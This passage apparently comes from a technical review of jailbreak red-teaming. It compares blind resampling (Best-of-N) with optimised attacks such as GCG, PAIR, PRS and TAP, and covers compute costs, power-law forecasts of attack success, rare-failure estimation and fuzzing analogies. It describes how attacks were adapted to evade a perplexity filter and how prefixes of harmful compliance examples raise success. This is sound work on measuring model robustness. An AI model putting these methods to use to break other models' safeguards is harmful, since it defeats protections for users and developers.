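| Access to the model's weights | Not needed | Needed |

The number of queries depends on what counts as a query. GCG needs only 50 full replies here, but it runs 128,000 candidate strings through the model. Chao and colleagues' figure of 256,000 queries for GCG matches 500 steps of 512 candidates, so they appear to have counted every string that GCG tested. By that count, PAIR looked far more efficient than GCG.

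PAIR loses that advantage in a comparison based on computation. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested five optimised attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests. They counted the FLOPs used by every part of an attack, including any attacker model and judge. Across the models, GCG succeeded on an average of 28% of requests and PAIR on 13%. On Vicuna 13B, GCG succeeded on 70% and PAIR on 19%.

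PRS, a score-guided random search, was by far the best of the five attacks. It succeeded on 89% of requests on average and had the best combination of high success and low computation. PRS needs no gradient, which fits the evidence that gradients are a weak guide in text. But it is still an optimised attack, so its success isn't evidence for undirected variation.

Boreiko and colleagues also added a filter that rejected prompts containing very unusual pairs of tokens. The filter stopped PRS completely until they adapted the attack to avoid such pairs, after which it succeeded on 82% of requests. In a smaller test with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, the adapted attack succeeded on 62%, compared with 90% for the original attack without the filter. The median computation rose by about half, from the equivalent of roughly 10,000 replies of 256 tokens to 15,000. By the break-even rule, plain resampling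 would need a p of about 0.02% to match the original attack's 90% with the same computation. Boreiko and colleagues did not test resampling or any other undirected method, so their study can't show whether resampling would have matched it.

Counting FLOPs leaves out work that people did beforehand. As Boreiko and colleagues point out, a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that needs no computation. PRS and AutoDAN both start from text that people had prepared, so their FLOP totals are too low. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such templates have limited value because developers are likely to train new models to resist them. The templates are still an advantage while they work.

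Judging replies can also affect how best to divide the budget. Beyer and colleagues' figures count only the computation used to generate each reply. If judging a reply took as much computation as generating it, a GCG step would use as much as 46 judged replies, rather than 92 unjudged ones, and the break-even p for 50% success would rise to 0.006%, which is still very low. But if a person had to read every reply and took 30 seconds over each, 1,000 replies would take more than eight hours per request, while 50 would take 25 minutes. Optimisation could then cost less overall, despite its heavy use of hardware. A common compromise is to have people read only the replies that an automatic judge has flagged, but then they can't catch the failures the judge missed.

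Altering the prompt before every attempt takes more computation than resending it, because a tester who resends a prompt can store the model's processing of it and reuse it for every reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, processing a short prompt took about 2.4 trillion operations and generating a reply took 3.8 trillion, so altering the prompt for each reply takes about 1.6 times as much computation per attempt as resending it. Altering the prompt is still much better where it multiplies the success rate several times, as it did for Hughes and colleagues, but a small gain per attempt may disappear when both methods use the same amount of computation.

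The time a test takes also isn't directly proportional to its FLOPs. A model generates a reply one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle unless the tester runs many replies together. Drawing 1,000 replies one after another therefore takes much longer than a tester would expect from the FLOP count.

Access to the weights can determine which methods a tester can use, whatever they cost. A developer can run GCG on its own model, but an outside tester of a closed model can't, and may not get the token probabilities that PRS needs either. The outside tester can then choose among random variation, attacks such as PAIR that need only the text of replies, and prompts optimised on another model. For these testers, money is usually the relevant measure of cost, because providers charge for every token the model reads or writes.

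### Starting at random and switching

When the budget covers many requests instead of one, the tester also has to divide it between easy and hard ones. If the model would fail within ten replies to the original prompt, optimising that prompt is a waste.

Böhme and Paul, who derived bounds comparing random and systematic software testing, designed a hybrid of the two for a similar problem. It starts with random tests, which quickly find the large partitions, and switches to systematic testing when finding another partition at random is expected to take longer than running one systematic test.

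Suppose there are k partitions of equal size and a random test takes one unit of time. After j partitions have been found, a random test finds a new one with probability (k − j)/k, so the expected wait is k/(k − j) units. Once j exceeds k(1 − 1/c), this wait is longer than c, the time a systematic test takes to find a new partition. With 1,000 partitions and c = 5, systematic testing becomes faster after 800 have been found. Random testing takes about 1,600 units to find those 800, and systematic testing takes 1,000 to find the other 200, for a total of 2,600. Systematic testing alone would take 5,000 units and random testing alone about 7,500.

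Böhme and Paul prove that the hybrid is, on average, at least as fast as either method at finding any given number of partitions. Random testing takes longer to find a new partition after each discovery, while the time per systematic test stays the same, so the hybrid only has to use whichever method is faster at each point. The proof assumes that the tester knows c, that c never changes and that switching takes no time.

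In the simulations, the hybrid switched when the time since the last discovery exceeded c², a rule a tester could follow in practice. The hybrid still matched or beat the better of the two methods almost everywhere. The exception was the most uneven distribution of partition sizes, where it sometimes covered slightly less of the input space than the better method.

The idea carries over to jailbreak tests if a discovery means breaking another request. Best-of-N's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how quickly the number of attempts per discovery can rise. With up to 50 attempts at each of the 159 requests, it broke about 53 of them, which is at most 150 attempts per success. Going from 1,000 to 7,200 attempts at each request broke about 22 more, but each took more than 10,000 attempts on average. Somewhere between those points, a good optimised attack could become the more efficient way to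 break the next request.

It is hard to know when to switch from sampling to optimising. Böhme and Paul's systematic tester checks a new partition with every test, and each test takes a known amount of time. An optimised attack has no such guarantee, and the requests left over from random testing are the most likely to resist it too. A tester would need to try the optimiser on a few of these requests to estimate how much of the budget it uses per success.

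A tester can combine the hybrid, which samples first, with Beyer and colleagues' usual schedule, which samples last. The tester would resample every request a few times, set aside those that produce a safety failure, optimise prompts for the rest and then sample again from the improved prompts.

### Random alterations around an optimised prompt

Hughes and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a prefix to every request and then randomly altering both. For the GPT and Gemini models, they found prefixes with a variant of PAIR, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote a prefix until it worked on a batch of four requests. This failed on the Claude models, so they used a prefix of 100 examples of a model complying with other harmful requests, collected from earlier Best-of-N successes. The table compares the combination with ordinary Best-of-N over 6,000 attempts.

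| Model | Success at 6,000, standard | Success at 6,000, with prefix | Attempts with prefix to match standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 89% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 97% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 57% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 94% | 71 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix cut the attempts needed for 74% success from 6,000 to 218. (The paper's introduction gives 274, but only 218 fits the 28-fold reduction it reports.) Neither method was as effective alone. The prefix without random alterations succeeded on 6.3% of the requests, and Best-of-N without the prefix reached only 50% after 250 attempts.

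With images, the prefix sometimes accounted for nearly all of the success, leaving little for random alteration to add. Against Gemini 1.5 Flash, three attempts with a prefix matched the success of 6,000 without one.

The savings in attempts don't account for the work of finding the prefixes. One search on a batch of four requests takes at most 30 rounds, or 120 replies from the target, far fewer than thousands of attempts at each of 159 requests. But Hughes and colleagues ran many searches and repeatedly revised the attacker model's instructions by hand. That effort is easier to justify when a prefix works on many requests.

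On Claude, the prefix also made every attempt take more computation. If each of its 100 examples were 200 tokens long, the model would have to read about 20,000 extra tokens per attempt. The order of the examples changed at random each time, so the tester couldn't simply store the model's processing of the prefix and reuse it. With requests of 50 tokens and replies of 256, 218 attempts would use about 4.4 million tokens, compared with 1.8 million for 6,000 ordinary attempts. An attack that needs 28 times fewer attempts could therefore take more than twice as much computation.

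## How rare failures are and how success grows with attempts

The break-even rule for resampling assumes that every request has the same per-attempt success rate, p. In practice, p varies widely between requests, and this variation can matter more than the average. The table gives the attack success rate for three invented sets of requests, each with an average p of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | A tenth have p = 10%, the rest zero | p varies smoothly, with many requests near zero |
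|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% | 73% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% | 89% |

A tester who sent each request once could not tell the three sets apart. After 100 attempts at each request, 63% of the requests in the first set have produced a failure, compared with 10% in the second, where more attempts won't raise the figure.

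For a given average p, variation between requests never raises ASR@N. The chance that all N attempts at a request fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so its average over varied requests is at least as high as its value at the average p. Calculating ASR@N from the average p therefore gives only an upper limit. Random testing works well when most requests have a p high enough for an attempt to be likely to succeed within the budget, but the average can look good even when most requests fall short of that.

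### From varied requests to a power law

The last column of the table uses a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with α = 0.4 and β = 39.6. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). Because α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards p = 0, so many requests are nearly safe.

Let U(N) be the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, which is the average of (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, so the integral has a known value:

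U(N) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves

U(N) ≈ C N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The share of requests still unbroken follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor, 10^α. With α at 0.4 the factor is 2.5, and the unbroken share falls from 27% after 1,000 attempts to 11% after 10,000. The requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those whose per-attempt success probability p is below about 1/N, and in a Beta distribution their share is roughly proportional to (1/N)^α.

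Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that for large N, the share still unbroken after N attempts depends almost entirely on the density of per-attempt success probabilities p near zero. If that density is proportional to p^(b−1), the unbroken share falls as N^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in the results also implies a density of that shape near zero.

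For any single request, the chance of having seen no failure still falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because the easy requests succeed early and only the harder ones remain. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this with the Best-of-N data on 159 HarmBench requests. Llama 3 8B had failed faster than a power law, and they found that every request to it had succeeded within the attempt budget, so there were no nearly safe requests to slow the average down.

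### Forecasting from a small test

Hughes and colleagues had already found the pattern by plotting their results. They fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this is the same law with b in place of α. The two differ when success is low. At a success rate of 10%, −log(ASR) is 2.3 and the unbroken share is 0.9.

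The value of b was similar for many models, while the value of a varied widely. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rates of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000 give a value of about 0.28 for b. If the same curve continued, reaching a 95% success rate would take about 3 million attempts per request.

Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Forecasts for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high, and underestimating the risk is more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it. Success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging the replies. The attack had stopped at some replies that people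 later decided were harmless, so those requests never got their remaining attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, needed only 100 attempts per request to forecast the result of 1,000. They fitted a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request, then used the power law to extend the measured result:

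U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should remain after 1,000. (A larger α means faster progress, although one passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

Across three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, scored by two judges, the Beta method had an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. For random alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77% and the Beta method 89%, while the true figure was 93%.

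The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, beat random alterations on GPT-4.1-mini when each had a single attempt, but random alterations had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random alterations had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

Random alterations did not do best in every comparison. The developers had trained this version of ADV-LLM on Llama 3 8B, and on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B it succeeded on every request, compared with 98% for random alterations. The third attack, Jailbreak-R1, uses a model trained to rewrite requests with varied strategies, and it beat random alterations on both targets after 1,000 attempts. The reversal does show that comparing methods at one attempt can lead a tester who can make 20 attempts to choose the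 wrong one.

The fitted α and β apply to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

### Does the power law hold?

Two other papers from 2026 dispute the power law, for different reasons. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, add an exponential factor:

U(N) ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

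μ depends on the safest requests. If some of them are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only a power law with exponent ν remains. If even the safest request fails on 1% of attempts, μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts the exponential factor alone cuts the share of requests still unbroken to less than 1 in 20,000.

They found that success on plain requests grew slowly with more attempts, following a power law. When they added strings made with GCG to requests for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, growth became much faster and fitted the exponential form. For a stronger OpenAI model, growth stayed close to a power law even under attack. On this account, a good optimiser raises both the average p and p on the hardest requests, and repeated sampling then succeeds on those requests quickly. That would help explain why sampling 50 replies after GCG did so much better than plain resampling on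 the hardened Llama 2.

Biroli disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p, averaged over alterations, follows a bell curve across requests, so p is roughly log-normal. A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with a similar centre. As attempts accumulate, the hard requests therefore run out faster than a power law predicts, and the exponent rises.

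On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent did rise, from 0.33 at around 30 attempts to 0.89 at around 3,000, a range in which no single request dominated the result. Biroli then fitted the log-normal model to results from up to 100 alterations of each request and forecast the share of requests still unbroken after as many as 10,000 alterations. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was typically off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models. The log-normal model also forecast better than the Beta method under a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

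The lead matters less than these factors suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point fewer than one request in 1,000 was expected to have resisted every attempt. The forecast also required a lot of sampling, since the fit used 30,000 replies per request (300 for each of 100 alterations) to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. A developer would save effort only by applying the fit to new requests or to much larger numbers of attempts.

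Biroli offers another explanation for the exponential growth that Halder and colleagues reported. Any finite set of requests must end up on an exponential curve if every p is above zero, because eventually only the hardest request has yet to succeed, and the chance that all N attempts at it fail is (1 − p)^N. When Biroli drew random subsets from 400 requests, the larger subsets switched to exponential growth later, as this explanation predicts.

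Both explanations could be right. GCG may raise p on the hardest request in the set, which would make the change happen earlier. But Biroli tested random alterations, and the model doesn't cover iterative attacks such as GCG. Repeating the GCG experiment with more requests would show whether the change again happens later.

Errors by the judge can produce the same curve. On the smaller Qwen model, exponential growth began after about 100 attempts under the main judge. For the 20 hardest requests, human reviewers examined replies that only this judge had flagged and found 2 of 97 harmful. The judge was wrongly flagging about 1.4% of replies to these requests, which is enough to make almost any request appear broken within a few hundred attempts. When both judges had to agree, 39 of the 400 requests survived all 10,000 attempts. Showing that enough sampling breaks every request therefore requires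 a judge that almost never flags harmless replies.

### Several replies to each alteration

Biroli treats the number of alterations, N, and the number of replies to each, M, as separate budgets. One reply per alteration is best if every attempt takes the same amount of compute, but further replies to a prompt take less because the model has already processed the prompt.

Let r be the computation needed to process a prompt divided by the computation needed to generate one reply. For the smaller Qwen model, Biroli calculates that the best number of replies per alteration, M, is about 1.3 when r is 0.1, 4.3 when r is 1, and 9.1 when r is 4. In measurements by Beyer and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, r is about 0.6. With that value and the Qwen fit, three replies per alteration work best, achieving the same success as single replies with about a sixth less computation. The saving is useful but small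 compared with the differences between attacks, and it disappears for a tester who pays for the prompt again with every reply.

### One attempt at each of many prompts

Forecasts for Best-of-N depend on the hardest requests, since those are the ones left after many attempts. A company about to release a model has to worry instead about prompts with an unusually high p. Users will send so many different prompts that one of these may be among them, even if a test of 1,000 prompts found nothing.

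Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures. Their method relies on measuring p, the probability that a prompt produces a harmful reply, which is possible even when every reply so far has been safe. With access to token probabilities, a tester can calculate the chance of one particular harmful reply without waiting for the model to produce it.

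They convert each prompt's p into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest p among many more prompts.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by a constant. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 1.2 million attempts and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 22,000. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 14 to 10. The same ratio gives about 7.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts (one failure in about 1,300 attempts) and 5.1 for the worst of 100,000 (one in about 160). Testers could therefore use a small test that produced no failures to predict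 that a larger set of prompts would include one that fails fairly often.

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues then measured the chance that each prompt would get a specific harmful answer from Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the highest chance 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

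The bell curve performs poorly here, but this is not evidence against the log-normal model for Best-of-N. Jones and colleagues fitted their curve to a different transformation of p, and they needed it to be accurate for the prompts most likely to fail, whereas Biroli needed accuracy for the prompts least likely to fail.

Forecasting the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment was harder. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That may still be accurate enough for a developer to tell a remote risk from a near certainty, but it is too rough for setting a precise limit. In a smaller test that sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would fail on more than half of attempts.

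The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a new kind of jailbreak could invalidate a forecast. The experiments covered up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. The tester could generate many prompts with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 10 to 100 times fewer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were better and its results improved faster as the number of prompts grew, but Haiku was still the right choice because it could write ten times as many. Choosing by forecast was correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often right. Accuracy rose to 79% in settings where the better choice led by more than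 a factor of 100.

### Why the next bug costs more than the last

Software testers have met the same problem when adding computers to a fuzzing campaign. In the model used by Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, a random test triggers bug i with probability p_i. The expected number of different bugs found in n tests is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n],

where the sum runs over all the bugs. This is the formula for repeated attempts, applied to each bug and added up.

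A bug that each test has probability p_i of finding takes about 1/p_i tests to find. Doubling the number of machines doubles the tests run per hour, which halves the time needed to find that bug. But new bugs take more and more tests to find, because the campaign has already found those with a high p_i. Suppose a program has ten bugs that take about 1,000 tests each to find, ten that take about 10,000, ten that take about 100,000 and so on. Each group of ten then takes ten times as many tests as the last, so finding new bugs at a steady rate requires exponential growth in the number of machines.

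Böhme and Falk tested this on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. In most cases, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new bugs or newly reached pieces of code. For some programs, the number rose even more slowly. They report that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find as many vulnerabilities as one machine found in nearly six hours.

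Böhme and Falk have stronger evidence that each new bug takes more machines to find than that extra machines find known bugs faster. They simulated extra machines by dividing the times in their records, as if the machines could share work perfectly, and faster rediscovery of known bugs follows directly from that assumption. The growing number of machines needed for new bugs comes from the data, since it depends on how late in the real campaigns those bugs were found. Sharing work takes some effort in practice, so the true number would be higher still.

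The programs that generated the tests, AFL and LibFuzzer, are greybox fuzzers, which means they use feedback about code coverage. The effort required evidently still grew exponentially despite this feedback, though the mathematical model covers only fuzzing without it.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding new bugs. Google then runs 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more in a month. A large random campaign can therefore give a defender a lasting lead over attackers who use the same method. It gives much less protection against an attacker who uses a different method, because the p_i are different and a bug that the first fuzzer almost never triggers may be easy to find.

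Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they resampled replies from Llama 3.1 8B, with a fairly steady gain for each tenfold increase in replies. A power law with a small α looks much the same over a limited range, because N^(−α) is then close to 1 − α log N.

### Where blind sampling becomes hopeless

If each attempt at a request has a small chance p of producing a failure, a tester needs about 3/p independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The table shows how long this takes at 0.14 seconds per attempt, the speed Vega and colleagues measured on Llama 2 7B. It also shows the chance of seeing a failure within 10,000 attempts, the maximum in the main Best-of-N tests.

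| Per-attempt success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time | Chance within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 42 seconds | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 minutes | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 70 minutes | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12 hours | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 days | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 13 years | 0.001% |

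When failures occur in at least about 1 in 1,000 samples, blind sampling takes so little compute that there is little reason to start with anything else. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the choice depends on how much compute the optimiser needs and whether it works on the model. For 250 steps of GCG, the break-even failure rate for a 50% chance of success was about 3 in 100,000.

When p is below about 1 in a million, blind sampling is impractical for most testers. At 1 in a million, a hundred machines would cut the time for one request from five days to a little over an hour, but they would still need about seven weeks to test 1,000 requests. At 1 in a billion, they would need seven weeks for one request. The tester has to find inputs with a higher p, or estimate p without waiting for a failure, as Jones and colleagues do with token probabilities.

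Rare failures can still matter after release. If a model answers a billion prompts a day and fails on one in a million, it fails about 1,000 times a day. Yet a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 99% chance of finding no failures.

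## Whether the search signal points towards failures

When failures are too rare for blind sampling to find, a tester needs some sign of which inputs are closer to causing one. An optimised attack gets this from its search signal, the quantity it tries to raise or lower at each step. In GCG, the signal is only indirectly related to harm. A gradient predicts how a token swap will change the loss, the loss measures how unlikely a particular compliant opening is, and the attack relies on a harmful reply following that opening. If any of these links is weak, the loss can fall steadily without the attack finding more failures.

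### Why gradients predict token swaps badly

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Let e be the vector of the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. GCG in effect estimates the change in loss as

ΔL ≈ g · (e′ − e).

The estimate is accurate for very small moves. An attacker altering an image can make a tiny change, recalculate the gradient and repeat. In text, there are no valid tokens between e and e′, so the attacker has to jump the whole distance at once, and the loss can curve in ways that the gradient at e doesn't show. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text brittle for this reason.

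In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual change in loss. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related problem with GCG's estimate, which multiplies the length of a jump by how well it matches the downhill direction given by the gradient. A long jump in a poor direction can therefore outrank a short one in a good direction. For example, a replacement 1 unit away that scores 0.9 out of 1 for direction is rated 0.9, while one 5 units away that scores 0.3 is rated 1.5. GCG ranks the second higher, although the estimate is less reliable over longer distances. When Li and colleagues added a penalty for distance, agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.044 to 0.285, which is still low.

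Even so, the gradient contains some information. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Among the tokens GCG shortlisted, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements were mostly near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, higher-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient may therefore be better at excluding poor tokens than at ordering the good ones. Jailbreaks have a different objective, so the pattern may not hold for them.

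### Replacing the gradient with random choice

A tester can see how much the gradient contributes to GCG by proposing its swaps at random and still using the measured loss to choose which one to keep. This score-guided random search is still an optimised attack.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, ran this comparison on 50 prompt-injection examples. Both versions started from the same random 20-token string and ran for 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step. The average difference in the best loss they reached was close to zero. Either version could be far ahead on a single run, but the leads shrank when the researchers averaged several runs with different starting strings. A tester who ran each version only once could easily have mistaken luck for an effect of the gradient.

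Success rates show a similar pattern. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time on the small model Qwen3-4B, and gradient-guided ones about 25%. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) gave both methods 250,000 loss measurements on Llama 2 7B. Random proposals succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

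The number of candidates helps explain why the gradient makes so little difference. Suppose 3% of the gradient's proposals would lower the loss, compared with 1% of random ones. With 512 candidates per step, the random version has a 99% chance of including at least one improvement. The gradient should matter more when improvements are very rare. If the rates were 0.03% and 0.01%, for example, the chances would be about 14% with the gradient and 5% with random proposals.

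Removing the loss as well has a much larger effect. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary GCG with a version that estimates the gradient from the model's internal state, and with a single random string that nobody has scored or improved.

| Target and source | Gradient proposals, scored | Random proposals, scored | One random string, unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
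| Qwen3-4B, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | 25% | 33% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 7B, Nurlanov and colleagues | 45% | 42% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* | 49% | Not tested | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* | 17% | Not tested | 8% |

The estimated gradient worked about as well as the real one, with success rates of 51% on Qwen2.5-3B and 19% on Llama 2. This also suggests that the exact gradient matters little as long as the attack measures the loss.

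The last column can't show how much using the loss helps for a given budget, because the random string had only one attempt. If each random string had the same 5.9% chance of causing a failure on every request to Qwen2.5-3B, 12 strings per request would match GCG. The real number is probably higher, because some requests are much harder than others. However, GCG also measures the loss of many candidates before it produces its one string.

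### When the score improves but the replies don't

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a harmful reply, because a model can begin with the target phrase and then refuse, or comply but give a useless answer. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mostly makes refusals rarer.

Nurlanov and colleagues tried to close this gap by choosing prompts differently after the search had finished. They recorded every prompt the search tried, picked 100, and used a classifier to check the full reply to each. When they picked mainly for low loss, about 78% of requests had a prompt that worked. When they picked half for low loss and half from random points in the search, this rose to 86%. Many of the prompts with the lowest loss were near-copies of each other, so they tended to fail together.

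This way of choosing prompts accounted for most of the difference between the basic random search, at 42%, and the full method, at 80%. But the full method checked up to 100 replies for each request, while the basic search and GCG had only one attempt. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts, as it did when Beyer and colleagues sampled more replies.

A judge's score is closer to the real objective than the loss, but it can also mislead. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes tests of TAP, a method related to PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once and drops the least promising. The judge, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's first response and scored how far the agent seemed to be following the injected instruction. The researchers then checked whether the agent had carried out the action, for example by looking for a sent email.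 On Qwen3-4B, the judge caught every successful attack, but only 52% of the attacks it predicted would succeed did so. On GPT-5, that share was 29%.

These false alarms can do more damage during a search than in a final count. TAP stops when the average score passes a threshold, so a false alarm can end the search before it finds a working attack.

TAP still succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23% for GCG. This is weak evidence that TAP's search signal points towards failures, because a generic injection often worked on the first attempt, before the attacker model received any feedback. A good starting prompt can make a search look more effective than it is, as with many of the attacks that Beyer and colleagues tested.

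There is no gap between score and failure when the score measures the failure itself. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly attacked classifiers, such as models that label emails as spam. An attack succeeds if the label changes, and the loss directly measures how close the model is to choosing the wrong label. For comparison, they also tried up to 1,280 random strings per example. On three of the tasks, GCG tested the same number of strings, in ten rounds of 128 candidates.

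Howe and colleagues treat GCG as the stronger attack, and their training experiments support this. After they trained small models to resist random strings, GCG's success rate fell from over 95% to under 75%, but larger models gained little protection. The random strings had evidently missed many of the weaknesses that GCG could find. An optimiser that works well on a safety classifier may still be poor at eliciting harmful replies, because for that it has to rely on a proxy.

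### When ten random tries beat a gradient

Even a score that measures the failure directly can be hard for a search to follow. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) tried to fool image classifiers by rotating each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its width. They chose the rotation and shift with a gradient method, with a grid search, or by taking the most damaging of ten random combinations. The grid search was the most effective, followed by the random combinations and then the gradient method.

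The search space has only three dimensions: angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift. A grid with 31 angles and five shifts in each direction has 775 combinations, few enough to test them all. If a fifth of the space fools the classifier, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding a failure. The √d penalty for moving in a random direction is only about 1.7 in three dimensions, whereas it was about 388 for a colour image in which every pixel value could change.

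The classifier's loss also rises and falls many times as the picture is rotated, and a gradient method tends to climb to the nearest peak and stop there. Each random sample is independent of the last, so it can reach a higher peak elsewhere.

Only the ruggedness also applies to GCG's strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^125 possible strings of 25 tokens, so no random sample could cover a meaningful share of them. Random proposals can compete with gradient-guided ones there because the search still uses the loss to decide which proposals to keep. The image result is a better guide to tests that vary only a few settings, such as the speed and pitch of a spoken request.

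### Code coverage as a signal

Greybox fuzzers use a different signal, whether an input reached new code. Suppose a program runs some faulty code only if four bytes of the input match a fixed value. A blind fuzzer that chooses the four bytes at random needs 2^32 tests on average, or about 4.3 billion.

If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte lets the input reach new code, and a greybox fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. If each mutation changes one of the four bytes at random, finding the next correct byte takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tests on average, so finding all four takes about 4,100. This feedback cuts the number of tests by a factor of about a million compared with guessing all four bytes at once. But if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three correct bytes reaches no new code, so the feedback doesn't help.

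A test may also run the faulty code without triggering the fault. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (Fioraldi, 2020) notes that fuzzers that cover more code tend to find more bugs, because a test can't trigger a fault in code it never runs. But a line that divides by a variable may run millions of times without crashing if the variable is never zero. Once a fuzzer has reached all the code it can, it can't use coverage to choose which values to try next.

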